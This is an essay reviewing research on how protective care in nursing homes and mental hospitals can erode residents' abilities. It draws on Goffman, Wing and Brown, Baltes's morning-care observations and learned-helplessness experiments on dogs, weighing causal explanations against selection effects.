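# How protective custody can reduce the competence of the people it protects

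## What a dependency spiral is and how one could be recognised

A dependency spiral is a loop in which protection makes a person less competent, or makes them seem so, and this real or apparent loss of competence becomes the reason for keeping or extending the protection. Protective custody here means any arrangement, legal or merely practical, in which a guardian controls the choices or surroundings of another person, the ward, for the ward's own good. It does not refer to the prison term. The guardian may be a relative, a nursing home, someone appointed by a court or, in principle, a piece of software.

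Such a loop is easy to picture in a care home. Suppose a woman can still dress herself when she moves in, but it takes her twenty-five minutes. The morning assistant has six other residents to get up before breakfast and can dress the woman in five minutes, so the assistant dresses her every day. A year later, a new assistant hands the woman her blouse, and she can't manage the buttons. The new assistant concludes that she needs full help with dressing and writes that into her care plan.

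Real cases tend to lack some of these pieces. *The distinctiveness of human aging II* (Dannefer, Kelley and Okunade, 2026) retells a meal in a good American nursing home. Janet Gelein, a nurse practitioner working there as a participant-observer, was spoon-feeding a resident, Emily, and began to wonder whether Emily needed the help. She closed her hand around Emily's on the spoon for a few mouthfuls, then put the pudding in front of her and suggested she eat it on her own. Emily finished the dish. When Gelein reported this, staff and administrators answered, "yes, we know, but we don't have time."

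### The four links

The story of the woman and her blouse breaks down into four steps, and a spiral needs every one of them:

1. The guardian acts for the ward, doing the task or making the decision in the ward's place.
2. The ward practises less, expects less of herself, or gets fewer chances to try.
3. Her competence falls, or at least her performance does.
4. The guardian reads the fall as need, and keeps the protection or adds to it.

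Guardians take over mostly for mundane reasons. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral choices and enabling conditions for implementing independence-supportive care among nursing assistants*, interviewed 12 assistants from five nursing homes in Hunan Province, China. One said that bathing residents is much faster than having them bathe themselves. Another wanted residents to move more but feared losing wages if something went wrong. A third preferred looking after bedridden people because they can't fall. Families often encouraged assistants to take over, since some judged the home by how much the staff did. The interviews were short, the group was small, and nobody measured the residents, but the assistants' accounts of their motives are believable, partly because they had little to gain by admitting to them.

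Changes in the ward's practice and expectations are harder to see from outside. The Hunan assistants described residents who, after long and extensive help, had grown used to it and no longer trusted themselves to manage. A resident in *Residents' experiences of paternalism in nursing homes* spoke of having surrendered to the caregivers, as the ones who knew about such things. Dannefer and colleagues connect this with the sociologist Vern Bengtson's "cycle of induced incompetence", in which other people take an old person's ordinary slips as signs of decline and the old person comes to agree with them. They borrow an illustration from Samuel Johnson, in which an old man who mislays his hat decides that he must be getting old, while a young man thinks only that he has mislaid it. Reward is also a mechanism, and a plainer one. Barton, Baltes and Orzech (1980), in *Etiology of dependence in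 older nursing home residents during morning care*, started from earlier findings that dependent and independent behaviour both change with the responses they receive, and recorded exchanges between 17 staff and 36 residents.

The last step, from a fall in competence to a need for help, often happens on paper. Several of the Hunan assistants worked from the care level on a resident's assessment form, a single grade that can easily hide the fact that she still feeds herself. Need can also spread from one part of life to another. The 14 professionals interviewed for *Care for older adults with disabilities in Long Term Care Facility* tended to treat physical dependence as a sign of mental decline, so a resident who lost the use of her legs risked losing her say in other matters too.

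Loss of skill under care is part of a dependency spiral only if somebody uses the loss as grounds for continued or wider control. A man whose wife has cooked for forty years may be unable to make himself a meal at seventy because he has had so little practice. He is dependent, but he is not in a spiral, because nobody cites this as a reason to manage his money. Evidence that help reduces practice, and that less practice reduces ability, establishes only this kind of dependence.

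Guardians don't always respond to a decline with more custody. A care provider quoted in *Quality of Life of Older Persons* complained that untrained carers in private homes had made semi-dependent people totally dependent, because changing a diaper was more convenient than getting the person moving. The provider said its own staff responded to the same dependence with physical therapy, and that the clients regained some independence. The provider was comparing rivals' work with its own, which makes the account somewhat less reliable, but it still shows that the same decline can lead to more custody or to less.

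By this standard, Emily's case is an incomplete dependency spiral, because her carers knew she could feed herself and kept feeding her to save time. The spiral would be complete if an assessor who had never met her saw her being fed and recorded that she needed it.

### Competence, performance and excess disability

Emily could feed herself but did not. Competence is what a person could do or decide unaided, given a fair chance to try, and performance is what others see the person do under present conditions. The University of Sydney's *ICF at a glance* (2023) describes a similar distinction in the World Health Organization's classification of functioning. "Capacity" is what someone can do in a standardised environment, often a clinical assessment, and "performance" is what the person does in their usual environment. Capacity is close to competence but not identical, because a single test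 in a strange room is standardised but not necessarily fair, particularly for someone with dementia who hasn't held a toothbrush in months.

Excess disability is the clinical term for the part of a person's disability that their illness doesn't explain. Hanniffy and Kelly (2025), in *Using Behavioural Skills Training with Healthcare Staff to Promote Greater Independence*, attribute it in dementia care to disempowerment and to narrow ideas of what people with dementia can do, which together leave them few opportunities to use their remaining abilities. The term covers both competence that has declined and competence that is intact but unused, so a finding of excess disability doesn't show which has happened.

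Hanniffy and Kelly's experiment suggests one way to find out what a person can still do. They trained three assistants at a dementia respite centre to help people stand, drink and brush their teeth by offering the least help first. The assistant gives a spoken prompt and waits three seconds. If nothing happens, she adds a gesture, then demonstrates the movement, and only then helps physically. All three trainees learned the method, and two weeks later they were still getting about 93 per cent of the steps right on average. The experiment measured the staff, so it doesn't show how much more the people in their care did for themselves. But the prompts also provide a rough measure of competence, because the amount of help someone needs before they start to move is evidence of the abilities they still have.

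How fast an ability comes back also helps show whether it was ever lost. Emily needed only part of one meal, which is too short a time to relearn eating, so she had almost certainly kept the ability throughout. The clients who improved with physical therapy had probably lost something real, though recoverable. Some losses will be permanent. If the woman with the blouse truly can't dress herself any more, the assistant who says that she needs help is right. The fourth link can therefore occur even when the guardian is right about the ward's present state. The guardian's error, if there is one, is to take today's need as proof that the help was necessary from the start.

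### Three other explanations

A ward who can do less than she once could, or less than people outside custody, may be in a dependency spiral, but there are three standard reasons to doubt it.

One is a selection effect, in which less able people are more likely to enter custody in the first place. *Inequality in housing transitions during cognitive decline* describes how trouble with tasks such as managing money and medication makes it harder for people with dementia to keep living at home and raises their chance of moving into a nursing home. Residents would therefore do worse than their former neighbours on arrival, before receiving any care. One of the Hunan assistants made the same point, saying that families would not have sent residents who could take care of themselves. That is probably right about the average resident, but it doesn't show whether a particular resident can, for example,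 hold a spoon.

Surveys taken at one moment have great trouble showing whether custody made people less competent or whether less competent people were placed in custody. *Employment status and perceived health in the Hordaland Health Study (HUSK)* faces a similar problem with disability benefits, though these are not a form of custody. People on benefits reported much worse health than people in work. This could be because the system had correctly picked out those least able to work, or because losing a normal role in life is itself disabling. The study also looked at unemployed people, who had lost that role too but had not needed a medical diagnosis to qualify. They reported worse health than people in work, but the difference was much smaller. Selection therefore plausibly explains most of the gap between people on benefits and people in work, and loss of role explains a smaller part.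 Even that smaller part is uncertain, since poor health also causes people to lose their jobs.

People in care may also decline because of an illness that would have run its course anyway. *Course of activities of daily living in nursing home residents with dementia* followed 582 people from admission, assessing them every six months for three years. Their ability to look after themselves fell over that time, and it was lower in those with more severe dementia. Because everyone in the study lived in a nursing home, the decline alone can't show whether the home or the disease was responsible.

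The last possibility is that the person still has the ability but her surroundings hide it. If Emily looks helpless because staff feed her, and someone then cites her helplessness as a reason to feed her, that is a spiral even though she has lost no competence. Hidden ability is therefore evidence against a loss of competence, but it is evidence against a spiral only when something unrelated to protection hides the ability. For example, Chen and colleagues heard that some homes lacked suitable assistive devices, so assistants lifted residents by hand. A resident who could get out of a chair with a proper frame, but can't without one, is limited by a lack of equipment rather than by overprotection.

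In practice the explanations are hard to tell apart. One Hunan assistant described an older woman who disliked lying in bed and insisted on her wheelchair until she broke her leg and had to stay in bed. After that she refused the chair, said that sitting up made her dizzy, and no longer wanted to get out of bed at all. The dizziness could come from the long rest, from some illness, or from both. Her reluctance could be habit or good sense. It isn't clear from the assistant's account, and probably no one at the bedside could tell either.

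### The comparison with less protection

Distinguishing a dependency spiral from decline caused by illness would require comparing the ward's condition now with the condition she would be in now had she received less protection. Her condition at admission is not a suitable comparison, because illness has also affected her since then. Nor are people living at home, because people who enter custody already differ from those who don't.

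Suppose dressing has ten steps, and the woman could do eight of them when she arrived. Today, given patience and a fair trial, she can do three. If the staff had left more of the dressing to her, she would now be able to do six. She has therefore lost five steps, two because of illness and three because of disuse in custody. But on an ordinary morning the staff do all ten, so she appears to have lost all eight, including the three she can still do. A guardian who attributes all eight to illness is right that it has reduced her competence, but overestimates its effect by a factor of four.

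The six is the number that matters, but the guardian can almost never observe it, because each ward lives only one history, either with the help or without it. Help also removes the chances to see what a ward can do. If someone else does up a woman's buttons, nobody finds out whether she can do it herself. Guardians also have more incentive to prevent accidents than to notice lost abilities. A fall has a date, a witness and perhaps a complaint from the family, whereas the loss of three steps of dressing over a year produces no incident report. A guardian who eventually lets the ward try will learn only what she can do now. If she fails, she may have been going to decline anyway, or a year of help may equally have caused the decline. A proper withdrawal test therefore needs to compare people who have just lost the help with similar people who never had it.

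Less protection would not necessarily be better. *What do we know about nursing practice in relation to functional ability*, a scoping review, reports a perception that nurses took over self-care tasks regardless of the person's ability, which is consistent with a dependency spiral. It also reports that older people could have more difficulty, and need more help, than their nurses realised.

Immanuel Kant's 1784 essay *What is Enlightenment?* blames guardians for the fact that most people let others think for them. Kant says the guardians first make their "domestic cattle" dumb and ensure that they dare not take a step without the harness of the cart. The guardians only then point out the danger of walking alone. Kant thought this danger exaggerated, since a few falls would teach people to manage without the harness. This was a confident guess about an outcome that guardians don't see. Yet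 he thought one example of a fall was enough to frighten most people out of trying again.

Kant's essay describes nearly the whole loop, but a different person makes the inference. In the care home, the guardian looks at the ward and infers a need. In Kant's essay, the ward infers it from a danger the guardian has pointed out, and stays dependent out of fear. Kant also saw that wards can find the arrangement comfortable. He wrote that someone with a book to do his understanding and a physician to choose his diet need not think so long as he can pay. Some residents in Hunan told their assistants much the same about washing and dressing. Two parts of Kant's account fit the care home less well. He gave the guardians a purpose, but an assistant with seven people to wash has none beyond finishing the shift. His example is also a child learning to walk, who is getting stronger and for whom a fall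 does little harm. At eighty-five a fall can break a hip, so the danger of walking alone has to be assessed case by case, and Kant offered no evidence on it.

Observations inside institutions and guardianship court records mainly provide evidence about how guardians take over and how they treat a decline in competence as a need for protection. Laboratory experiments, randomised trials and studies of people who leave institutions or rely on AI provide evidence about whether losing practice or control reduces what people can do. Mathematical models can show only whether the four links would sustain one another if they were joined.

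## Observation inside mental hospitals and nursing homes

In the mid-1950s the sociologist Erving Goffman spent a year inside St. Elizabeths, a federal psychiatric hospital in Washington, DC, with more than 7,000 patients. He worked as an aide to the athletic director and could wander the hospital freely. Only a handful of administrators knew what he was really doing there, according to Gambino's 2013 history, *Erving Goffman's Asylums and Institutional Culture in the Mid-twentieth-century United States*. Most patients stayed for weeks or months, but those who didn't recover could easily spend the rest of their lives there.

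Goffman's *Asylums* (1961), which came out of that year, argued that much of the odd behaviour in a mental hospital is a reasonable response to living in one. If so, the staff were treating as illness behaviour that the hospital had partly caused. Goffman called such a place a total institution, meaning one where many people in the same position live and work under one formal administration, cut off from the rest of society for a long time. Some total institutions are plainly protective custody, such as homes for the aged, the blind and orphans, whose residents are "felt to be both incapable and harmless". Mental hospitals are protective custody too, although their patients supposedly also pose some danger to others. But Goffman also counted prisons, army barracks, ships and monasteries as total institutions.

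This breadth makes the book harder to use as evidence about protection, because a finding about concentration camps may not apply to a home for the aged. Jones and Fowles (1984), in *Total institutions*, explain that Goffman was describing an ideal type, a pure case to compare with real institutions, which need not have all of its features. They also mention that some of his nastiest examples come from concentration camps and political prisons.

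### Admission, disculturation and looping

According to Jones and Fowles, staff may take down a new arrival's life history, weigh him, fingerprint him, examine him and make him take a bath, possibly without privacy. They may also replace his clothes with standard ones, and perhaps take his comb and razor. The official reason is administrative necessity, but Goffman thought the real purpose was to strip away the man's outside roles, such as husband or bus driver, and leave him only the role of inmate. From then on he does almost everything with the same large group, on a timetable set by officials.

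Goffman called the eventual result "disculturation", an unlearning that leaves a person temporarily unable to manage some parts of life outside. A man who hasn't chosen a meal, a companion or a bedtime for five years is out of practice at choosing. Jones and Fowles omit "temporarily" from their summary and write that the patient may simply be incapable of normal living when he goes home. The omission matters because someone who is out of practice for three weeks after discharge is harmed much less than someone who can never run a household again. Goffman did his fieldwork inside the hospital, so it can't show which outcome is more common.

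In "looping," a patient complains about his treatment and the staff record the complaint as a symptom. In Jones and Fowles's version, staff take the fact that he defends himself as proof against him. The abstract of a later edition of the essay, credited to Goffman and Helmreich, connects looping with the loss of separate audiences. Outside the hospital, a man can be sullen at work and cheerful at home without his boss finding out. In the hospital, the same staff see him work, eat, sleep and quarrel, and can check what he says about himself in one setting against his conduct in another.

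Looping is an example of the fourth link in a dependency spiral, in which a guardian reads the ward's behaviour as a need for more custody. It can happen even when the ward has lost no competence. The mistake is about probability, because a protest is evidence of illness only to the extent that ill patients protest more than healthy people would in the same position. If 80 per cent of ill patients and 80 per cent of healthy people would object to a locked door, an objection shouldn't change the doctor's opinion. Staff can't disregard all protests, because some do come from illness, as when a patient believes that the kitchen is poisoning him. But doctors in a locked hospital rarely see how healthy people would behave in the same conditions.

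According to Jones and Fowles, Goffman thought that patients could withdraw, fight the system, pay it lip service, or sincerely accept the institution's view of them. Only sincere acceptance satisfied the authorities. Staff could treat anything else, even silence, as a refusal to cooperate and use it as an excuse to keep the patient longer. On this account, patients were most likely to look well if they stopped judging their own case. Goffman gave no count of how often any of this happened, so looping is best treated as a possible mechanism of unknown frequency.

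Goffman also noticed that patients' behavior could mislead the people watching them. He thought a new patient might stand alone or refuse to talk so as not to confirm what he had become in other people's eyes, and a nurse could easily mistake this for a symptom. Goffman's earlier *The Presentation of Self in Everyday Life* (1959) repeated a report that sympathetic patients sometimes faked bizarre symptoms to avoid disappointing student nurses. It also quoted the psychiatrist Harry Stack Sullivan, who believed that patients at one large hospital had often won their release by learning to hide their symptoms. These anecdotes are second-hand, but they illustrate how patients can look less or more capable than they are.

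### The patients' newspapers and councils

Patients never speak for themselves in *Asylums*, and it isn't clear that Goffman ever interviewed them in detail. Gambino read what patients and staff at St. Elizabeths had written, and found a livelier place than Goffman described. In the 1940s patients started two newspapers, the *Elizabethan* and the *Howard Hall Journal*, in which they complained about losing the vote and about a rule against seeing their own medical records. When officials set up weekly meetings in Howard Hall, which held the forensic patients, the patients elected officers and adopted parliamentary procedure. An administrator counted a dozen patient government groups in the hospital by 1956. In 1958 many patients were taking requests for privileges to a board of fellow patients, which made recommendations to the medical staff.

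Editing a newspaper or chairing a meeting takes a fair amount of competence, and these patients managed it in custody. A nurse familiar with one hospital ward's council thought its members had gained confidence and a sense of responsibility. Goffman knew about the newspapers and councils, but saw them mainly as a new way for staff to extend their control. Patients could voice complaints, and in return the staff expected them to move closer to the staff's idea of a good patient. Gambino thinks Goffman failed to appreciate what the patients could do. Both may be right, at least as far as skill is concerned, because a council that helps the staff keep order still gives its chairman practice at running a meeting.

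Gambino acknowledges that his sources underrepresent the patients whose lives most resembled Goffman's account, since they were unlikely to write for a newspaper or join a dance class. The new activities also made more difference to acutely ill patients than to those who had lived in the hospital for months or years without improving. St. Elizabeths spent more per patient than nearly any other hospital in the country. Gambino therefore has the least evidence about long-stay patients in poor hospitals, whom a dependency spiral should harm most. Goffman recalled watching patients from good wards act out the supposedly past horrors of asylum life on stage, while conditions just as bad existed a few buildings away.

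Neither Goffman nor Gambino ever measured anyone's abilities. Goffman's evidence makes it plausible that hospital routine removed patients' need to make decisions, but Gambino's strongly suggests that at least some patients in custody were still able to make them.

### Institutional neurosis

The psychiatrist Russell Barton, who is not the Barton of the morning-care study, described the harm as a disease in a book that first appeared in 1959. In its third edition, Barton (1976), in *Institutional Neurosis*, gives the symptoms as apathy, lack of initiative, submissiveness, and loss of interest in anything that isn't personal or immediate. Sometimes the patient shows no resentment even at harsh or unfair orders. Barton considered the cause uncertain but connected the condition with eight features of hospital life:

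- isolation from life outside the hospital
- having nothing to do
- cruelty, bullying and mockery
- domineering staff
- losing one's friends, belongings and private occasions
- medication
- the atmosphere of the hospital ward
- having little to look forward to after discharge

His proposed treatment reverses these conditions one by one. To counter idleness, for example, he wanted a sequence of useful occupation, recreation and social events for fourteen hours a day, seven days a week.

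Several of Barton's eight conditions deprive patients of practice at making decisions. A patient with no work, no possessions and a bossy nurse has few decisions to make and little reason to make them. But the conditions tend to occur together in a bad hospital, so an observer can't tell which of them matters. The neurosis is also hard to distinguish from other causes of the same behaviour. Schizophrenia can make people apathetic and withdrawn wherever they live, and so can heavy sedation. Apathy may even be a reasonable response to having nowhere else to go. Barton discussed how to tell the condition apart from other disorders, with good reason, because an observer would see much the same thing in each case.

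Researchers also used a broader term, institutionalism, for the apathy, loss of initiative and reluctance to leave that they blamed on long residence in an institution. The term covers both what a person can do and what they want. J. K. Wing, a British psychiatrist, measured some of its components separately.

### Length of stay and the wish to leave

Wing (1962) rated the symptoms, behaviour and attitudes to discharge of men with schizophrenia in two London mental hospitals. He took random samples of men under sixty who had been there for at least two years. Men who had stayed longer were more likely to have unfavourable attitudes to discharge, even after Wing allowed for age and type of symptoms. But length of stay was not significantly associated with symptoms, and only one item of behaviour on the ward varied with it. Wing suggested that patients gradually become indifferent to events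 outside the hospital.

The men who had been there longest mostly behaved no worse than the others, which counts against the idea that long custody steadily destroys competence. Wing added that he couldn't exclude rapid changes, or a deterioration before the two-year point. That is a sizeable gap, since the first two years include the admission procedures that Goffman thought so damaging.

The result about attitudes is also uncertain because Wing compared men with different lengths of stay, and those who most wanted to leave may already have gone. Suppose 100 men enter a hospital, 50 keen to leave and 50 reluctant, and none ever changes his mind. If a fifth of the remaining keen men and a twentieth of the remaining reluctant men leave each year, about 35 men will be left after ten years, and about 30 of them will be reluctant. A visitor might well conclude that the hospital had made long-stay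 patients reluctant to go home. This selection effect comes from who leaves custody, and adjusting for age and symptoms doesn't remove it.

Wing repeated the finding in later work, and *The nature of institutionalism in mental hospitals* treats this gradual acquiescence in hospital life as central to institutionalism. Even if hospitals cause the change, it is not obviously a loss of competence. A man who has lost his job, his lodgings and most of his friends over fifteen years may judge, correctly, that the hospital is now his best option. His reluctance to leave would still keep him in custody, and custody would have helped cause it, but teaching him skills such as cooking wouldn't be enough to get him out.

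### Three hospitals in the 1960s, and a fourth in 1990

Wing and his colleague G. W. Brown then examined whether poor surroundings make patients worse. Their book *Institutionalism and Schizophrenia* (1970) covers women with schizophrenia in three British mental hospitals from 1960 to 1968. The three samples did not differ significantly in age or length of stay, so these factors are less likely to explain any differences between the hospitals' patients.

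The researchers interviewed the patients to rate their clinical condition. They measured the surroundings partly by asking nurses about each patient's life and partly by counting her possessions. After the first survey in 1960, they returned to two of the three hospitals, Mapperley and Severalls, in 1962, and to all three in 1964. They collected more data in January 1968. A different person counted the possessions each time, and the nurses who gave information about a patient had usually changed as well (Wing 1970, *Changes in patients and environment, 1960–1964*). The researchers never looked at their earlier notes before making new observations. These precautions made it harder for anyone to find an improvement just because they expected one.

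In 1960, patients' poorer social surroundings were strongly associated with more severe "clinical poverty", which covers blunted emotion, poverty of speech and social withdrawal. Either could cause the other, though. Nurses talk less to a woman who barely speaks, and she gets fewer invitations, so her surroundings may be poor because she is withdrawn.

The repeat surveys were a better test because Wing and Brown had specific expectations about what would change. They expected better surroundings to reduce flat emotion, poor speech and withdrawal, mostly in the patients whose own surroundings had changed. Florid symptoms, such as delusions, should respond less, and attitudes to discharge should on balance stay the same. Any clinical improvement should also be independent of changes in the prescribing of phenothiazines, a group of antipsychotic drugs. A general rise in staff optimism or a better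 drug would probably improve more of these things together.

Conditions improved in all three hospitals. In the book's closing chapter, Wing (1970) found it very difficult to resist the conclusion that "a substantial proportion, though by no means all" of the long-stay patients' morbidity was a product of their environment. Curson, Pantelis and colleagues (1992), in *Institutionalism and Schizophrenia 30 Years on*, summarised the same research more cautiously, as showing a weak causal relationship in a proportion of patients. The more cautious summary seems more reliable, because the strong result is the 1960 correlation, which can't show what caused what, and the evidence from change over time, which does bear on causes, is weaker.

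Even a weak effect would be important, because it would mean that some of what looked like schizophrenia was excess disability. Wing and Brown distinguished between impairments a patient had before the illness, those that are part of the illness, and those that build up afterwards. Custody could do harm by adding to the third kind. Their results suggest that some of this harm is reversible. Wing was less sure how much could be reversed, and warned that reform "may itself have a natural history and an end".

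In many cases, nobody asked patients in impoverished surroundings to do anything. This differs from the care home, where an assistant dresses a woman who could dress herself, because the patients weren't necessarily getting too much help. Neglect and excessive help both remove practice, but they need different remedies. A hospital that cut back on help to avoid dependency could easily increase neglect.

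In 1990, Curson and colleagues used Wing and Brown's instruments to study long-stay patients with schizophrenia at a fourth British mental hospital. The association between poor surroundings and clinical poverty was much weaker than it had been in 1960. Reluctance to leave was unrelated to length of stay, which contradicts what Wing had found twice. Four-fifths of the patients did nothing for more than five hours a day. The patients spent more time doing nothing than those in the least stimulating of the three original hospitals had thirty years earlier, even though there were now far more nurses per patient.

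Curson and colleagues found no significant difference in severity of illness between the patients of 1960 and those of 1990. If idleness were a major cause of withdrawal, the 1990 patients should have been in a worse state. Of all the results in the hospital research, this is the hardest to reconcile with the theory.

The 1990 findings don't rule out a harmful effect of idleness, for two reasons. When nearly everyone in a hospital is idle, idleness varies too little to correlate strongly with anything, so a real effect can look small. The patients of 1990 were also the ones who remained after decades of discharges, so they may have been more severely ill to begin with, and their condition may have depended less on their surroundings. But more severe illness and idler surroundings should each have made these patients look worse than those surveyed thirty years earlier, and they didn't. Better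 treatment might have made up the difference, but nobody can tell from two surveys done so far apart in different hospitals.

*Institutionalisation and the Long-Term Course of Schizophrenia* groups Curson and colleagues with two earlier papers that also questioned the concept of institutionalisation. It calls the timing ironic, because researchers were questioning the concept just as the mass discharge of patients was making some of the practices behind it easier to see. Following patients after discharge is a more direct way to find out what they could have done all along.

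### Morning care, one act at a time

The psychologist Margret Baltes and her colleagues studied nursing homes at a much smaller scale, looking at what staff do just after a resident does something for herself or fails to. In a study of morning care, Barton and colleagues recorded interactions daily over 23 days, noting each act in order and classifying it. A resident's act could be independent, such as washing her own face, or dependent, such as waiting for someone to wash it. A staff member's act could support independence, such as encouraging her to carry on, or support dependence, such as doing the task for her. They recorded 1,428 acts, 563 by residents and 865 by staff.

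The order matters because totals don't show which acts staff respond to with help. If staff help in 60 of every 100 responses overall, and also after 60 of every 100 independent acts, then acting independently has made no difference to how often the resident gets help. If they help after 90 of every 100 dependent acts, then acting dependently has made help more likely. The analysis therefore compares how often a response follows a particular act with how often it occurs overall.

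Residents most often acted independently, while staff most often supported dependence. When a resident acted dependently, staff usually supported that dependence. They also responded to independent acts by supporting dependence more often than by supporting independence. For example, a resident who began buttoning her own clothes was more likely to have someone take over than to be told she was doing well.

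Baltes's group also observed 6 staff with 48 patients, and this work is usually summarized as showing that dependent acts draw help while independent ones are mostly ignored. Baltes called the pattern of helping after dependent acts the dependency-support script, where a script is a routine that people follow without deciding on it each time. Her group's replication, *On the social ecology of dependence and independence*, fits the summary better than the original study does. The researchers watched 40 residents for 14 days on each of three occasions, three months apart. Support reliably followed dependent self-care, but no particular response reliably followed independent self-care.

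The two results can both be true. Staff who take over at the same rate whatever a resident does will often take over after an independent act, even though the act has no effect on them. The word "ignored" may then be slightly misleading, because the assistant is equally likely to reach for the buttons whether or not the resident makes an effort.

Help also brings company. Staff may be the people a resident sees most, and being dressed can be among the longer conversations of her day. If dependence reliably gets attention, acting dependent is sensible, and someone might do it while keeping all her skills. This differs from learned helplessness, in which people stop trying because their actions have made no difference, since the residents' dependent behaviour greatly affected the attention they received. A resident who has learned to act dependent might recover quickly if independence also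 brought company.

It is less clear that the script made residents more dependent over time. If staff were steadily training them into dependence, residents should have grown more dependent between the first and last observations, about six months apart, but their behaviour was highly stable. Long-term residents should also have been more dependent than recent arrivals, but the pattern was similar whatever the length of stay. Perhaps the training happens in the first few weeks and then levels off, or perhaps it has less effect than the staff's behaviour would suggest. Barton and colleagues inferred that something other than the staff sustained independent behaviour, possibly the resident's own satisfaction, and its effect seems to have been fairly strong.

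Staff may also have helped the residents who needed it. An assistant who has washed the same woman for a year knows things about her shoulder that an observer recording their behaviour does not. Recording who responds to whom can establish that staff reward dependence, but randomised trials are needed to test whether the reward reduces residents' abilities.

The script doesn't seem to be limited to institutions. In 1992 Baltes extended the observations to 22 older people living at home and found the same support for dependence. A relative at home doesn't have six other people to get up before breakfast, so the time pressure that nursing assistants describe probably isn't the whole explanation.

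### Residents who needed little care

Harm from custody is easiest to detect in people who needed little care when they entered it, because illness explains less of what happens to them. *Clinical characteristics and six-month outcomes of nursing home residents*, which used American data from 1990 and 1993, reports that up to 30 per cent of nursing home residents depend very little on others for everyday activities.

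In *The influence of nursing home residency*, Walsh and Waldmann (2008) tested 50 low-dependency residents of 17 private nursing homes in Ireland and 50 older people living in the community. The tests covered sight, hearing, dexterity, reaction time, memory, depression and self-esteem. The researchers then used cluster analysis to group people with similar scores, without using any information about where each person lived. The better-performing of the two resulting groups contained 48 of the 50 community residents, and the other contained 44 of the 50 nursing home residents.

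The two samples differed from the start, which makes this very clean split less alarming. The nursing home residents were 80.1 years old on average and the community residents 71.4, and the oldest person in the community sample was 80. Walsh and Waldmann recruited the community sample through community groups and active retirement groups, whose members are probably fitter and more sociable than most people their age. Everyone took the tests only once. Walsh and Waldmann accept that they can't attribute the difference to the homes.

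Six of the nursing home residents performed like people in the community. One was an 87-year-old woman who still drove, visited friends and volunteered for a meals service. She had moved in because her cook had retired and she didn't want to train another. Another was an 88-year-old man who had lived in his home for three and a half years, drove every day and had just published his autobiography. A widow who had attempted suicide at home called the institution her "safe haven". Custody had evidently not made these people incompetent, and it had probably helped the widow.

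Walsh and Waldmann credit the homes for the performance of the six residents in the higher-performing group. All six lived in four of the 17 homes, and those four had flexible schedules, encouraged independence and had the largest shares of low-dependency residents. Their own figures make this explanation rather weak. Of the 16 people they tested in those four homes, 10 still fell into the lower-performing group. Five other homes also had flexible schedules, but none of the 14 people tested there reached the higher group. Two of the four homes had only 23 per cent low-dependency residents, while a couple of the others had 20 or 21 per cent. Walsh and Waldmann also looked for what the four homes had in common only after they knew who had done well.

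A simpler explanation is that several of the six were capable when they arrived. Few people enter a nursing home because they want company or don't want to replace a cook. Loss of functional independence is a much more common reason, as *Gender-related ADL performance of old people* points out. Among the recently admitted Swiss residents in that study, those with poor balance, incontinence, or impaired cognition or vision were less able to manage everyday activities. A home can worsen some of these problems, but it is unlikely to have caused most of them in people who have just moved in.

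Following residents over time avoids the mismatch between people inside and outside the home, but it provides no comparison with people who had less protection. Carpenter, Hastie and colleagues followed 7,001 American residents with moderate dementia and 4,616 with severe dementia. They left out anyone with another illness, which removes some of the competing explanations for a decline, but the dementia itself could still explain it.

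Carpenter and colleagues also included only people who had been in a nursing home for more than 90 days. The American study of low-dependency residents required more than 60 days, and Wing required two years. These rules are practical because many short-stay patients soon leave. But a new resident finds out in the first weeks whether anyone will wait while she does up her own buttons. If she gives up quickly, a study that starts on day 91 will use her reduced ability as the baseline and miss the earlier loss. To measure that loss, researchers would have to test people before they move in and again within weeks, and do the same with similar people who were about to move but stayed at home.

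## Laboratory experiments on helplessness and loss of control

Researchers who observed hospitals and nursing homes couldn't choose who lived there, so they had trouble separating the effects of custody from residents' existing problems. In a laboratory, researchers can start with similar subjects, take control away from some of them, and test everyone soon afterwards. The best-known experiments of this kind concern learned helplessness, a failure to try to escape harm after exposure to uncontrollable harm. The first ones used electric shocks on dogs, a treatment very different from everyday care such as help with getting dressed.

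### Dogs with and without control

Researchers discovered the effect by accident. In *From helplessness to controllability*, Baratta, Seligman and Maier (2023) recall that two graduate students at the University of Pennsylvania had exposed dogs to tones paired with shocks. Most of these dogs later failed to learn to escape a shock by jumping over a barrier, which other dogs learned easily. In 1967 Overmier and Seligman showed that inescapable shocks had this effect even without the tone. But the shocked dogs differed from untreated dogs in two ways: they had been in pain, and they had been unable to stop it.

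In *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock*, Seligman and Maier (1967) used three groups of eight dogs to separate the effects of shock from the effects of having no control over it. Dogs in the escape group hung in a hammock and could stop each of 64 shocks by pressing a panel with their heads. Dogs in the "yoked" group received shocks in the same hammock, but their panels did nothing, and each shock lasted as long as the escape group had taken, on average, to stop the corresponding one. The third group got no shocks. A day later, every dog had ten trials in a box with two compartments separated by a barrier. In each trial, the lights dimmed and a shock followed ten seconds later unless the dog jumped the barrier.

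Six of the eight yoked dogs failed on nine or more of the ten trials, compared with one of the eight unshocked dogs and none of the escape dogs. The yoked dogs had received as much shock as the escape dogs, 226 seconds in total, so comparing the two groups separates the effect of lacking control from the effect of the shock itself. If pain alone made dogs passive, the escape dogs should have been passive too, but they did about as well as the unshocked dogs.

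Seligman and Maier dropped two dogs from the escape group for failing to learn to use the panel, which may have made that group look better than it was. They tested one of the two in the box 48 hours later, and it escaped normally. This is weak evidence that dropping the dogs made no difference, because Overmier and Seligman had found that the effect of inescapable shock disappears within 48 hours anyway. Still, if both dogs had been counted as failures, two of ten dogs in the escape group would have failed, compared with six of eight in the inescapable-shock group, which is a large difference for such small groups.

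The explanation at the time depended on a precise definition of control. An animal has no control over an outcome when the outcome is equally likely whether or not it acts:

P(outcome | act) = P(outcome | no act)

Suppose a nursing home resident is clean by eight o'clock on 95 mornings in 100, whether she starts washing herself or waits for the assistant. She has no control over being clean by eight, even though she nearly always is. Seligman and Maier thought the yoked dogs had learned that the shock was equally likely to stop whatever they did, expected the same in the box, and so had little reason to try.

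In their second experiment, nine dogs had ten trials in the box before any inescapable shock. These dogs did not become helpless later, and they pressed the useless panels more often than dogs without that experience. Another nine dogs, whose early trials included shocks that jumping didn't stop, were not protected. Because earlier control can protect against helplessness, it is risky to apply the main result to people who enter care late in life. A woman who has run a household for fifty years has long experience of control, whereas most of the dogs had none in the laboratory. The main result may apply better to someone whose guardians have made the decisions since childhood.

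The helpless dogs could also recover. In *Alleviation of Learned Helplessness in the Dog*, Seligman, Maier and Geer (1968) repeatedly made such dogs perform the movement that ended the shock, and the dogs then began to escape. They had evidently been able to jump all along, so their performance had fallen rather than their ability. Janet Gelein did something similar, but much more gently, when she guided Emily's spoon for a few mouthfuls.

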